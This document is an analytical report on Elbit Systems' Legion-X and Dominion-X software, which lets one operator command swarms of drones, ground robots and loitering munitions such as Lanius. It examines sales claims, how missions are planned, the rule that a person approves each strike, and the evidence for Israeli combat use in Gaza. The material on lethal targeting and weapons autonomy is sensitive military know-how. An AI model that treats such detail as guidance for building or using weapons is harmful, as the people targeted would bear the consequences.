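# Elbit's Legion-X: Command Software for Swarms of Drones and Ground Robots

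## What is Legion-X, and how has Elbit sold it?

Legion-X is a command system for groups of unmanned machines. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, presented it in June 2022 as a way for one person to plan a mission, assign it to a mixed group of drones and ground robots, and supervise them while they carry it out. Elbit sells the software and the radios that link the machines to each other and to the operator, and buyers can use the system to control any compatible machine. In its 2022 sales brochure, *Legion-X*, Elbit also offers the system for unmanned craft on and under the sea, but the demonstrations that Elbit and reporters have described all took place on land, with drones, ground robots and small sensors.

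A swarm is a group of unmanned machines that share information and divide a task among themselves. Elbit calls a swarm "heterogeneous" when it includes different kinds of machines, such as four quadcopters and a wheeled vehicle. A ground robot is an unmanned land vehicle, such as Elbit's six-wheeled Rook. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. Elbit lists "coordinated strike after human confirmation" among Legion-X's features.

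Elbit employs more than 21,000 people, took in about $2.29 billion in the three months to the end of June 2026 and had $32 billion of orders still to fill, according to Elbit Systems' *One2Many* (2026). Legion-X came from its "C4I and Cyber" division, which makes command, communications and intelligence systems. The division works closely with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). In Breaking Defense's *Legion-X* (2023), its presenters say they supply the IDF with digital infrastructure, communications and networking. This connection probably helps the product, since an army can make little use of a swarm's video and target positions until they reach the networks its units already use.

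### From Torch-X to Dominion-X

Legion-X was previously called Torch-X RAS, for "robotic and autonomous system". In a release of 15 November, Elbit Systems (2021) described demonstrating the software under that name for a robotics experimentation programme of the Royal Netherlands Army. The demonstration took place in northern Israel on an unspecified date. In the first mission, three Thor drones, which are small multi-rotor aircraft, scouted a point of interest, and the software then sent a ground robot called Probot to gather more information. All four machines transmitted live video, and Elbit said automatic target recognition (software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data) helped find targets. In a second mission, two drones flew supplies to troops and returned by themselves. In a third, two Thors dropped ground sensors. The release does not describe any attack.

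Elbit added strikes to the programme when it adopted the new name. It invited customers at Eurosatory, an arms fair in Paris, to register for a live broadcast from a trial area in Israel on 14 June 2022. The company's notice, published by ASDNews a day earlier as *Elbit to Showcase New Capabilities During Eurosatory 2022* (2022), promised seven drones, two ground robots, five types of sensor and "strike capability", in open country and in a town. Williams (2022), in *Eurosatory 2022*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, describes a more modest demonstration than the notice suggested, in which drones and ground robots worked with soldiers to survey a mock urban area before an assault.

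The fullest outside account comes from a Breaking Defense reporter who attended a demonstration a year later in a field in central Israel. The article dates it to 10 July 2023, though one photo caption gives the month as June. Two drones took off from containers about the height of a person and scanned the ground. Two six-wheeled robots drove forward, one carrying a machine gun and the other releasing a tethered drone. Thor drones dropped fist-sized sensors, coloured like rocks or moss, that can detect vibrations from passing vehicles or people. The drones followed a white vehicle and then a man on foot, and one dropped a non-lethal munition near him to simulate an attack. A screen at an observation post showed the video and the machines' positions.

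Elbit chose the field and wrote the scenario. The reporter could confirm that the machines flew, found a man in the open and fed information into a shared picture, but not how they would cope with jamming or with people trying to hide. Elbit's account to the trade press, carried in Defence Industry Europe's *Elbit Systems demonstrates Legion-X concept*, emphasised search, detection and target recognition as ways to speed up the "sensor-to-shooter cycle", the interval between spotting a target and firing at it.

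On 18 February 2025 Elbit launched Dominion-X, which it called its "next-generation" operating system for unmanned machines. *Elbit Systems Unveils Dominion-X* (2025), EDR Magazine's reprint of the launch release, lists many features, including navigation without satellite signals, defence against enemy drones and precise homing on targets. Elbit also rated the system at technology readiness level 9, the top of a scale for rating how mature a technology is.

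On 9 September 2026, FUSE, the part of Elbit's C4I and Cyber division that used to trade as Flying Production, presented a portfolio with Dominion-X "at the core". The portfolio also includes swarm drones for seek-and-strike missions (Pirani-X), one-way attack drones and ground robots for fighting in towns, unmanned "wingmen" for armoured vehicles, and border patrol systems. FUSE has also bought a company that makes self-driving technology for ground vehicles, as Autonomy Global's *Elbit Systems FUSE Acquires BlueWhite Robotics to Expand AI-Powered Ground Autonomy* reports.

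### Is Dominion-X the same product?

Dominion-X appears to be largely Legion-X under a new name, judging by Elbit's own documents. *Legion-X AM-PM*, a 2022 Elbit Systems brochure, describes the two halves of the Legion-X software: autonomous management (AM), the operator's planning application, and platform management (PM), which runs on each machine. The Dominion-X product page opens with the same sentence as that brochure, except for the name. It has the same four headings (swarm autonomy, perception, networking and maintenance) with the same text under each, and it defines AM and PM in almost the same words. The 2025 launch release also reuses phrases from 2022, such as the "fusion and distillation" of information.

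Elbit Systems' downloadable brochure *Dominion-X* (2025) is version 2 of document EP22-MKT-023 and has a copyright date of 2022. Version 1 is the Legion-X AM-PM brochure. For version 2, Elbit changed "battle-tested" to "battle-proven", added "seek and strike" and "patrol" to the missions an operator can choose, and added mentions of obstacle avoidance and precise landing.

Elbit has also changed the name in an old announcement. In a release dated 12 January 2023 on its website, Elbit Systems UK (2023) now describes a small drone called Magni-X as able to join the "Dominion-X System", although Elbit did not launch Dominion-X until two years later. The copy in Joint Forces News' *Elbit Magni-X micro-UAS for British Army* still has "Legion-X" in that passage. Elbit Systems has kept the Legion-X web page and its old list of benefits, but calls the product there "Robotic and Autonomous Systems".

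Dominion-X is most likely Legion-X, developed further and renamed, but the documents do not prove this. Marketing departments reuse copy, and a code in the small print identifies a brochure, not a version of the software. Elbit could have rewritten the target recognition or the radio links from scratch and kept the old description. So Elbit's claims about Dominion-X in 2026 are weak evidence of what Legion-X could do in 2022.

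### The sales case

Elbit has changed the product's name more than its pitch, though the pitch became sharper in 2022. Elbit Systems' *Torch-X Robotics and Autonomous System (RAS)* (2022) is a brochure under the older name, with nearly the same text as the Legion-X brochure. It already includes the promises of "lethality" and a faster tempo of combat. The Legion-X version adds "enhance combat mass", "decrease risk and casualties" and the strike after human confirmation. It also adds urban warfare to the list of missions.

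Elbit argues roughly that a machine can enter a street or building first, so a soldier does not have to. One operator can run several machines, so a unit gains "combat mass", the amount of force it can bring to a fight, without adding people. Elbit also argues that more machines find more targets, and that software passes those targets on faster than soldiers could by radio. At the 2023 demonstration, a company representative spoke of giving a division 15 swarms instead of one.

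Each step is plausible, but Elbit's brochures don't quantify any of them. They give no figures for casualties avoided, seconds saved between detection and attack, or the number of machines one person can handle before missing something. The steps also conflict. If a person has to confirm every strike, that person's attention limits how fast the swarm can attack, and adding machines lengthens the queue of strikes awaiting confirmation. Elbit answers that the software reduces the operator's "cognitive load". That may well be true of flying and route planning, but it is less obviously true of deciding whether the figure in a video feed is a combatant.

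Elbit aims its claims about compatibility at procurement officials. It says Legion-X works with any machine that complies with ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used open framework for robot software, and that adaptors connect it to command systems an army already has. FUSE goes further, with kits that add autonomy to existing vehicles. CTech's *Elbit unveils FUSE to coordinate swarms of autonomous systems on the battlefield* points out that this would spare armies from replacing their fleets. The machines Elbit showed in 2023 were its own, so they were a poor test of compatibility. A British purchase is better evidence because its drones came from another maker, Easy Aerial, but Elbit did the integration itself, and a buyer who tried it alone might have a harder time.

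Elbit has advertised Lanius, a loitering munition it built from a racing quadcopter, as able to work alone or in a Legion-X swarm. Lanius weighs up to 1.25 kilograms at take-off, carries a 150-gram payload and flies for seven minutes, according to Lappin in *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*. It maps the inside of a building as it flies and looks for doors and windows to fly through. Elbit says that it can identify hostile people by itself but can attack only with an operator's approval. In the promotional film, as Lappin describes it, one Lanius explodes behind a gunman firing from a window. Another lands and waits for someone to come through a closed door, then rushes at that person and detonates.

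Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford who also works at Google DeepMind, took the film as a sign of where warfare is heading. In an excerpt from his 2025 book *These Strange New Minds*, published by Literary Hub as *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals*, he compares it to the trailer for a cheap action thriller. In the film, soldiers under fire "call in the Lanius", and a swarm flies up the stairwells, picks out the enemy and kills them. Summerfield counts Elbit among the companies developing systems that can decide to kill "without necessarily having to consult a human first".

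Elbit describes Lanius differently, and the film cannot settle the disagreement. It is a scripted advertisement, so it provides no evidence of how often the software would mistake a resident for a gunman, or what an operator would see before approving an attack. Summerfield also interprets "heterogeneous swarms", from Elbit's slogan for Legion-X, as airborne robots that hunt in a pack. This confuses the munition with the command system, which can direct a Lanius but can equally direct an unarmed drone that watches a fence. Still, Elbit invited that interpretation. To sell the promise of fewer soldiers at risk, the film shows machines doing the killing and emphasizes how quickly they do it.

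### Who has bought it

Announcements of Elbit's foreign sales are easy to misread, because buying a drone that can join a swarm is not the same as buying the software that makes it part of one.

Britain bought the software under its earlier name, Torch-X RAS. Janes' *UK FCG acquires nUAS from Elbit Systems and Atlas Dynamics*, citing Dominic Ferrett, an engineering manager at the defence ministry's procurement agency, reports that the purchase was for five systems with six drones each, for trials on Salisbury Plain. Elbit announced its selection on 30 March 2022. Jennings (2022) reported that the swarms were for surveillance and could keep watch for up to eight hours. Defence Procurement International's *Elbit Systems to Deliver Autonomous Swarms of VTOL UAS* confirms that Torch-X RAS would run them.

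Janes described a later exercise in which the Army showed the result by searching a wide area with six Falcon drones. "We have now proved the concept that one person can fly six drones," Ferrett said in the British Army's account, and DroneDJ (2022) repeated the remark that September. He hoped that one operator would eventually control thirty or forty. Ferrett's remark about six drones is the best outside support for Elbit's one-operator claim, but a competing system from Atlas Dynamics took part in the same demonstration, and he did not single out either system. Flying six drones on a search is also much less demanding than controlling a mixed force under fire.

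Britain's next order, in January 2023, was for the two-kilogram Magni-X drone. Elbit says Magni-X "can be integrated" with its swarm system, but it is unclear from this whether the Army ever did so. In March 2025 Elbit told Army Technology that British soldiers had been using Magni-X for 18 months and that the ministry had tried the larger Thor a month earlier.

The American award of 2026 looks similar. On 26 March, Mistral, a defence supplier in Maryland, won a $20,039,666 contract for "Mistral Thor System and payloads" as the only bidder, according to the Pentagon notice that HigherGov (2026) reproduces. Thor is an Elbit drone, and Mistral named FUSE as its partner in the release published as Soldier Systems Daily's *Mistral Inc Awarded US Army Contract to Provide THOR Group 2 UAS* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Ondas Holdings had bought Mistral for $175 million in late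 April. The U.S. Army's *US Army expands company-level SUAS solutions by adding three new systems* (2026) lists Thor as one of five small drones for the Army's infantry companies and does not mention swarm software. In its own release, carried in EDR Magazine's *Elbit Systems* (2026), Elbit credits Thor with "multi-platform operation" but does not name Dominion-X. The US Army has therefore bought a drone that Dominion-X can control, but these announcements give no sign that it bought Dominion-X.

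*Military modernization programs to be provided to European customer by Elbit Systems* (Taylor, 2026) reports that an unnamed European customer signed a bigger contract in May 2026, worth about $1.4 billion over five years, for unmanned systems, electronic warfare equipment, guided munitions and radios. Dominion-X would fit in such a package, but the equipment list does not establish that it is included.

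FUSE says that its systems are in service in Israel, the United States and Europe, and that they have logged more than a million flight hours and over 100,000 hours of autonomous driving. Those totals cover the whole portfolio, so they could include hours from a Thor that one soldier flies by hand as well as from a swarm under Dominion-X. FUSE does not give separate figures.

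## How does one operator direct a swarm?

A Legion-X operator gives the software a mission and then supervises the machines, without steering each one. In the simplest mission, which Elbit calls "scan and discover", drones alone search an area. Nearly all the detail comes from Elbit's brochures, in which the company describes most steps between planning and attack as automatic. Journalists have watched only a few of those steps.

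### Planning the mission

The operator first chooses a mission type from a list. In the 2022 AM-PM brochure, Elbit Systems gives force protection, scan and discover, and mapping as examples. The operator also defines the area, the take-off and landing zones, and the time and duration. From these inputs, the autonomous management application (AM) recommends which machines to send and plots a route for each. The operator approves the plan and can change it by hand.

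In Williams's account of the 2022 demonstration, the operator does more of the work. The operator selects machines from an inventory of what is available and which sensors each carries, then assigns them roles from a predefined list. The software plots the routes once the mission starts. The operator can also set flight altitudes, no-fly zones, and areas that ground robots must avoid.

The two accounts may describe different ways of using the same software. The later Dominion-X brochure lists the available machines and payloads among the operator's inputs, but says the software recommends the best ones, possibly by choosing from what the soldier says the unit has. Elbit gives no planning times, so it is hard to judge how much work the recommendation saves.

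### Launch, search and replacement

According to Elbit Systems' *Scan and Discover*, once the operator has approved the plan, the software automatically calculates how many drones to launch, launches them and works out their search patterns. The drones can launch from containers, as they did at the 2023 demonstration. Elbit Systems' *PIRANI-X Family* (2026) advertises a container called the Unmanned Tactical Force, which stores, launches and manages several drones.

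During the search, the operator's tablet shows where the machines are, what they have detected and the state of the mission. The software raises alerts and highlights points of interest. It can also build flat maps and three-dimensional models of open ground or buildings. An offline tool compares maps made at different times to find changes.

Small drones run out of power quickly, so the software automatically replaces those with low batteries, a process Elbit calls "hot-swap". At the 2023 demonstration, Elbit Systems said Legion-X could send a drone back to its container based on its remaining charge. A base could then keep drones overhead continuously by flying some while others charged. The Dominion-X launch notice, ASDNews' *Elbit Unveils Dominion-X* (2025), mentions "advanced handshake protocols" for these swaps. Elbit does not explain the term, but it presumably means that the replacement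 drone takes over the task before the other drone leaves.

### From detection to attack

Elbit's search kit uses some drones to scan the area and others to acquire targets. The scanning drones detect, classify and track objects. A target-acquisition drone can carry a laser designator, which marks a target so that a guided weapon can home in on it. In the successor kit, a drone can fly to a point of interest and aim its camera without an operator, according to Elbit Systems' *HuntAIR-X* (2025).

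Elbit says the swarm can designate "CAT 2 targets" but does not define the term. In US military usage, a category 2 location has an error of roughly 7 to 15 metres. If Elbit means the same thing, this is the closest its Legion-X brochures come to an accuracy figure, and it covers only a target's location, not whether the software has identified the target correctly. The brochures also use the abbreviation ATR for both "automatic target recognition" and "automatic target tracking". Tracking, which means keeping a camera on an object that someone has already selected, is much easier than identifying the object.

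Elbit publishes no algorithms, recognition accuracy, error rates or test results for the system. It calls Dominion-X's recognition "near-instantaneous", which describes only its speed. An operator would need the accuracy and error rates to know how far to trust an alert, because most people in a town are not combatants. As a hypothetical example, suppose a swarm films 1,000 people, ten of them armed, and the software labels 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so roughly five out of six alerts would be wrong.

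Elbit leaves the decision to attack to a person. Its "robotic strikers" (Lanius munitions and an armed Rook) "require human approval to engage with targets and threats", according to Elbit Systems' *Urban Warfare*. *These Israeli Urban Battlefield Assassin Drones Are Nightmare Fuel* (Helfrich, 2022) describes this step for Lanius in Elbit's promotional film, where a handheld screen displays a detected target and another screen lets the operator select an engagement.

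Two editions of the munition's data sheet, Elbit Systems' *LANIUS*, word the approval rule differently. One reads, "Attack missions require man-in-the-loop control to approve fire procedures." The other, to which Helfrich linked in November 2022, reads, "Human attack missions require man-in-the-loop approval for fire procedures." This narrower wording could mean that only attacks on people require approval, not an attack on a blocked door, or it may just be clumsy English. Both editions have the same document number, version number and copyright year, but the file names suggest that the broader wording is the later one.

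Neither edition explains how long the operator has to decide, whether one approval can cover several targets, or what a munition does if the operator refuses. The edition with the narrower wording describes an arming mechanism that can go from safe to armed and back. An operator might therefore be able to call off an attack after arming the munition, but Elbit does not describe the procedure.

Elbit Systems' *Forward Operational Base (FOB) protection* advertises "automatic threat interception (non-kinetic)", which would include jamming an enemy drone but not shooting it down. In its 2026 range, Elbit specifies human-in-the-loop control for FireFox-X, a squad-level drone weapon, but not for MagniXor, an "autonomous loitering munition" that can fly in a swarm. Because the brochure is short, this omission is weak evidence that MagniXor can attack without approval.

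### How AM and PM share the work

AM holds the plan for the whole group, and platform management (PM) turns it into instructions for the controllers that operate each machine's motors, cameras and other equipment. Elbit says the software runs on ordinary commercial computer modules that use Linux.

The decision management system (DMS) allocates tasks and lets the machines communicate as a team. Elbit puts a version of it on each machine. In Legion-X's forerunner, Torch-X RAS, groups of machines planned missions, travelled to set points and allocated search sectors among themselves, according to Shephard Media's *Elbit Systems demonstrates UAV swarm capability to Dutch Army*.

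Four drones searching a square kilometre might each take a quarter of it. If one left to follow a vehicle, the other three would have to widen their patterns to cover its sector. A central planner can assign every job, or the machines can bid for jobs based on their distance and battery charge. Central planning usually produces a better plan for the group, but bidding copes better when a machine loses contact. Elbit calls its method "dynamic, collaborative planning" and says it uses AI, but that description could fit either approach.

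Elbit says PM works "with or without constant connection" to AM. This probably means that a machine carries its part of the plan and enough software to continue if the link to the operator drops. A drone behind a building could finish its search pattern, avoid obstacles and report when it regained contact. It might also still exchange messages with nearby machines, because the AM-PM software supports DDS, a protocol Elbit uses for communication with and among the platforms.

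Even if a machine keeps searching after its link fails, the operator cannot approve any new target it finds until the link returns. Under Elbit's stated rule, the machine would have to hold its fire until then, unless the operator had approved that attack earlier. Elbit's brochures do not cover this case, and they set no limit on how long a machine may continue alone. Helfrich noted that Elbit had not explicitly said whether Lanius could carry on by itself after losing its connection.

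The links can run over a private mobile-phone network (LTE or 5G) or over software-defined radios, which an army can reprogram to change their signals. Elbit Systems claims that the network has "no single point of failure" and does not depend on GPS. The kits use AES-256, a standard encryption method that keeps an enemy from reading the messages but does not prevent jamming. Elbit gives no figures for how the network performs under jamming. The base-protection kit uses a radio network from Elbit's E-LynX family. The company added a model called E-LynX UxS to that family in June 2026, according to *Elbit Systems launches E-LynX UxS for unified platform communications* (Singsit, 2026).

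Elbit's claim that other makers' machines can join the swarm rests on open standards. Besides ROS, the software supports MAVLink, which carries commands to a drone's flight controls; JAUS, which does a similar job for ground robots; and Asterix, which carries detections and tracks. A drone that supports MAVLink can accept an instruction to fly to a point, but to be a full member of the swarm it would also need a computer able to run PM and working connections to its camera and radio.

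### Thor, Rook and Lanius

Thor is a folding quadcopter that fits in a backpack and, according to Elbit, takes less than two minutes to deploy. It can carry cameras, supplies, a laser designator or munitions to drop. Its published payload rose from 3 kg in the product notice *THOR Vertical Take-off and Landing (VTOL) Mini-UAS* (2018) to 10 kg in Elbit Systems' data sheet *THOR* (2022) and 13 kg in the later edition, *THOR* (2025). Elbit Systems' web page *Military tactical mini UAS platform* still lists 10 kg.

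These figures probably describe different versions of the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported a maximum take-off weight of 12.5 kg when Flying Production first showed Thor. Elbit listed 21 kg in its 2022 sheet and 25 kg in the later one. Payload also affects flying time. In the 2022 sheet, Elbit lists 70 minutes with a half-kilogram load, 40 minutes with 6 kg and 33 minutes with 9 kg.

Rook is much heavier, at 1,200 kg, and can carry another 1,200 kg. Elbit launched it with the robot maker Roboteam in November 2021 (Elbit Systems, 2021). It can move supplies, evacuate a casualty, launch drones or carry a remotely operated gun. Elbit lists its speed as 30 km/h and its driving time as up to eight hours.

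The data sheet, Elbit Systems' *ROOK*, also lists an "operating range" of 1,000 metres. A vehicle with those figures could drive much farther, so the number probably refers to its radio link. If so, a Rook would need a relay to work with drones searching an area several kilometres away. Elbit advertises operation beyond the line of sight, but the sheet does not explain how this fits with the 1,000-metre figure.

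Lanius processes images on board with an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a computer about the size of a credit card. It tracks its own position on a map as it builds the map, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which lets it navigate indoors, where satellite signals are poor. Elbit says Lanius can take off, navigate and scout without user intervention. According to Helfrich, it is unclear how reliably the software can tell combatants from non-combatants. To make up for the short flight time, a larger drone can carry three Lanius munitions to the building.

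### How big is the swarm?

Elbit sold Legion-X in kits for particular missions, and their contents indicate its scale better than the word "swarm" does. Elbit Systems' *Tactical Force Protection* gives the force-protection figures, and the brochures for searching, urban warfare and base protection give the others.

| Kit | Area | Drones | Drones in the air at once | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
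| Search | 1 km × 1 km | 8 scanning, 2 target-acquisition | 5 | None |
| Force protection | 200 m × 200 m | 4 with radar, 4 with cameras | 4 | 1 ground sensor |
| Urban warfare | Not given | 4 scanning, 2 target-acquisition, 2 Lanius carriers | 4 | 6 Lanius, 1 armed Rook |
| Base protection | 0.5 km × 2 km | 2 observation, 1 target-acquisition | Up to 3 | 1 Rook |

The search kit has ten drones and keeps five in the air at a time. Its eight scanning drones work in two shifts of four, and its two target-acquisition drones take turns. Each scanning drone in the air therefore covers a quarter of a square kilometre. If Thors flew the mission near their base with light cameras, keeping five of them up for 24 hours would take just over 100 launches, so automatic replacement would save a crew a great deal of work.

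Two shifts of drones are harder to sustain when the search area is farther away. Elbit says the area can be up to 15 km from the take-off and landing zone, although the 2022 sheet for the Thor drone lists its range as only 10 km. At 10 km and its top listed speed of 40 km/h, a Thor would spend 15 minutes flying each way and could watch for 40 minutes. During those 40 minutes, the other Thor would need 30 to fly home and back, leaving ten to change its battery.

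The later Thor can reach an area 15 km away, but at its top speed of 45 km/h it would need 20 minutes each way. That would leave it at most 30 minutes over the area, while its partner's round trip would take 40. Two shifts would therefore leave the area unwatched for at least ten minutes in every cycle, plus any time needed to change or charge batteries. The kit can use other drones, which may do better, but Thors working in two shifts could not keep the advertised continuous watch at the advertised distance.

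The force-protection kit puts four drones over a 200-metre square, one twenty-fifth the size of the search area. Elbit designed it to protect moving troops from approaching drones, people and vehicles, so the square is probably the space the troops occupy, and the radars probably cover ground well beyond it. The base-protection kit covers a square kilometre with three drones, but Elbit lists no second shift of drones for it. A base would have to rely on its Rook and ground sensors while the drones recharged, or use the optional tethered drone, which can usually draw power through its cable.

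The urban kit is the only one of the four with Lanius munitions. It contains 15 machines if each Lanius counts separately, but only four of its larger drones fly at a time, one of them carrying three Lanius. Elbit also offers less support for single-operator control of this kit. Its urban brochure contains a sentence reused from the search brochure, according to which one user can plan and monitor "the scan and discover mission". Elbit lists single-operator control among Legion-X's general features, but does not specifically claim that one person can run a building assault with this kit. The search, force-protection and urban kits each include two tablets, so a second soldier could share the work.

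These swarms are small compared with the one in an American experiment that Helfrich cites, in which, according to a US Army general, one operator controlled 50 or more drones over an urban area. Elbit Systems claims in its HuntAIR-X brochure and on its current web page, *HuntAIR-X*, that Dominion-X can control "an unlimited number" of drones, but the platoon kit described in both has five, or ten with replacements. "Unlimited" most plausibly means that the software has no fixed maximum, though radio capacity, launch space and the operator's attention would still limit the number.

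## Has the Israeli military used Legion-X in combat?

The Israeli military flew small swarms of Elbit drones over Gaza in May 2021, a year before Elbit introduced the name Legion-X. An early form of the software probably ran those swarms, but accounts from that year do not name it. Later evidence covers the units that received Elbit's swarms and the drones Israel bought for them, with little detail about missions.

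### Gaza, May 2021

During 11 days of fighting, armed groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells, many from launchers buried in places such as schoolyards and gardens. According to The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), the IDF sent small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza to find the launch sites, each drone watching its own patch of ground. After a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the site.

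A previously secret company of the Paratroopers Brigade flew the drones. Its commander, identified only as Major "Mem", told the Israeli news site Walla that the company had prepared for a year and flown more than 30 sorties. He said the swarms gathered intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks". Elbit made the drones and worked with the company during the fighting to improve the system.

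Mem's interview is the best public evidence that the IDF has used an Elbit swarm in combat, because he commanded the unit and spoke about a specific campaign. But he had an interest in presenting his new unit as a success, and the published remarks don't include how many launch sites the drones found or missed.

Defense Update, a trade publication, describes a larger role for the swarms. It says that a single company carried out more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres inside Gaza, and that the swarms located, designated and struck those targets within minutes. It wrongly says that the unit was in action on 6 May and that the conflict lasted 15 days. The campaign began on 10 May and lasted 11 days.

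The two accounts are closer than they look. Defense Update also says that the IDF's command network, Torch 750, can pass a target found by one unit to another that has a suitable weapon, such as an aircraft or a mortar firing guided bombs. If Defense Update counted every weapon the company could call on as part of the "swarm", the 30 missions may be Mem's 30 sorties. Mem's own words support The Times of Israel's narrower version, in which the swarms searched and other weapons attacked. Some of those weapons were also drones, but he did not say who flew them.

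*Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, makes a much stronger claim. According to its summary, the drones identified and attacked targets "without human intervention after mission launch" and killed numerous militants. The summary is labelled "AI generated", and nothing in Mem's remarks supports it. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site that relayed a New Scientist report on the flights, describes a person issuing commands and directing the group of drones.

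ForkLog also reports a military claim that the swarm could keep fighting after the enemy destroyed some of its drones. The idea that the swarm is independent may have come from this claim. But software can divide a lost drone's search area among the others without deciding whom to attack.

It is also unclear how much of the search the drones directed themselves. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel that with five drones, an operator can fly one and have the others copy it. With 50, he said, a more capable drone might choose which street to send five others to. The Gaza groups were small, and each drone had its own area to search, which an officer could have assigned before take-off. Inbar also doubted that these were the first swarm attacks anywhere, though he said they were among the first that Israel had officially acknowledged.

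### Were the 2021 swarms running Legion-X?

StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (December 2022) names Legion-X as the software used in the Gaza flights. It says quadcopters spotted the launch positions, the software passed on their locations, and aircraft, helicopter gunships or artillery attacked them. The Times of Israel reported the same division of roles.

The name Legion-X is harder to accept, because Elbit was still calling its swarm software Torch-X RAS six months after the fighting. StrategyPage says Legion-X was introduced in 2021 but cites no source. It also says Hamas commanders blamed their losses on bad luck, which an outside writer would have struggled to find out.

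Even so, StrategyPage may be right in substance. Since Legion-X was a new name for Torch-X RAS, a writer in late 2022 could reasonably have used it for the older software. According to Defense Update, Elbit was the "developer and integration partner" for the paratroopers' swarms and supplied the drones, the network and the command equipment. Elbit therefore most likely supplied the swarm software too. That software could have been Torch-X RAS or a prototype built for the unit, and Elbit could have changed either one a great deal before showing Legion-X.

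A swarm's connection to the Torch 750 network does not prove that the swarm runs on Legion-X, despite the network's name, because a swarm can send its findings to that network while different software directs the drones.

### The Seek and Strike units

The clearest link between Legion-X and Israeli combat units comes from *Israel Developing Drone Swarm for Urban Battlefield*, a Forbes article by the technology journalist David Hambling, published on 24 October 2022. Hambling (2022) reported that Israel was converting infantry support companies into "seek and strike" units with drone swarms, powered by Legion-X, to search buildings and carry out attacks.

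A support company traditionally provides an infantry battalion's heavier weapons, such as mortars. Defense Update reports that the paratroopers' swarm company, which it calls a "Seek-and-Destroy" company, was a converted mortar unit. After the 2021 fighting, the IDF's ground forces command recommended converting all the support companies in the regular army within a year. Hambling was therefore probably describing the expansion of a programme that had started with the paratroopers.

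His report is good evidence that the IDF was equipping units with Legion-X, but weaker evidence that they had fought with it. The combat he describes took place in the 2021 campaign, in which he says the drones carried out attacks as well as finding targets for guided mortars. His figure of more than 30 operations probably comes from the same military briefings as the other accounts, in which case it does not independently confirm them.

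On 3 December 2024, the Israel Ministry of Defense officially confirmed the swarms, though not Legion-X. In *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024), it announced several contracts worth about $40 million in total. Elbit would supply intelligence drones "capable of operating within Seek & Strike swarms", drones that combat forces could also use for attacks, small strike drones for urban missions, and communications equipment that could withstand disruption. The ministry's research directorate had developed the systems with Elbit and the IDF's ground forces.

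The ministry did not name a product. In *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, Lappin (2024) wrote for Janes that the order "likely" included small drones that use Legion-X. He called Thor the main Legion-X drone and described a newer version, TerminaThor, that can drop up to six 1.2-kilogram bomblets. The "mini-drone-based strike solutions for urban missions" sound like Lanius, but this is a guess from the wording.

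It seems likely that the IDF has used Legion-X in combat. Elbit makes the drones, the IDF has units called Seek and Strike, and Hambling had reported that Legion-X runs those units' swarms. But the contracts are for future deliveries, so they don't show what the IDF flew during the first year of the Gaza war. A drone that is "capable of operating" in a swarm may also fly alone most of the time.

### Has Legion-X been in use since October 2023?

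No public report from Gaza or Lebanon since October 2023 appears to name Legion-X and describe a mission it carried out. A photo caption in *Just another piece of kit?*, an Australian Aviation opinion article about drones in the Gaza conflict, comes closest: "Israel is using the Legion-X drone from Elbit Systems." The picture is Elbit's own, and Legion-X is command software, not a drone. The caption may reflect knowledge of Israeli operations, but a picture editor could just as easily have based it on a press release.

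Reporters who went into Gaza with the IDF saw tactics that would suit Legion-X. Breaking Defense (2024) spoke to members of the Multidimensional Unit, an experimental force also known as the Ghost Unit, whose ideas the paratroopers had used in 2021. In the article's example of how the unit might fight in a town, soldiers fly several small drones, wait for a threat to emerge, confirm that it is an enemy combatant, and then fire a precision mortar. A Jerusalem Post reporter later accompanied the same unit in Jabalya, in northern Gaza, and watched two small quadcopters take off one after the other.

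Neither scene shows which software was in use. Two soldiers with ordinary controllers could launch two quadcopters, and several pilots could coordinate a search by radio. A reporter would need to see the operator's screen, or hear from someone in the unit which system they were using, to identify a Legion-X mission.

The IDF rapidly expanded its use of small drones during the war, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Many of them were commercial models, so seeing a quadcopter over Gaza is weak evidence of an Elbit drone and even weaker evidence of an Elbit swarm.

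Lebanon might be the most likely place for the IDF to have used Legion-X, because Mem described the 2021 flights as a trial run for a war with Hezbollah. The IDF has since fought that war, and the Seek and Strike units may well have used their swarms in it. A lack of reports does not establish that they didn't, because Israel kept the paratroopers' swarms secret during the 2021 fighting and then allowed only part of the story to be published.

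The launch of FUSE in September 2026 revealed little about past operations. In *Elbit-FUSE unveils mass drone and robot swarm technology for IDF*, a Jerusalem Post reporter describes visiting the factory and seeing drones and robots at several stages of assembly. FUSE described a future attack in which hundreds of drones and dozens of armed vehicles take an enemy neighbourhood without a soldier entering it. The evening before, the IDF's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, had announced a new branch for robots, drones and AI, due to open by December. These plans suggest that the IDF wants much larger robotic forces than the 2021 swarms, but they are not evidence that Dominion-X has already directed such a force in battle.

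### Systems that are easy to mistake for Legion-X

Several other Israeli systems have better-documented combat records, and some closely match the popular description of Legion-X. The one most easily confused with it comes from XTEND, an Israeli drone company. In *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions* (Hambling, 2024), XTEND's founders describe one operator in Gaza managing a team of three to five drones or robots, which may include loitering munitions. Most of the drones hover by doors and windows as fixed cameras and alert the operator to possible threats, while the operator flies one of the others.

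XTEND's operator directs one drone at a time and uses the rest as lookouts, whereas Elbit advertises that a Legion-X operator can approve a plan and let the software run the whole group. The two could look the same from the ground. Ynet's *Israeli firm XTEND, whose drones reportedly killed Sinwar, wins major US defense* describes XTEND's "human-guided swarms" and reports that the IDF already uses the company's attack drone system. XTEND developed that system with the same defence ministry directorate that works with Elbit.

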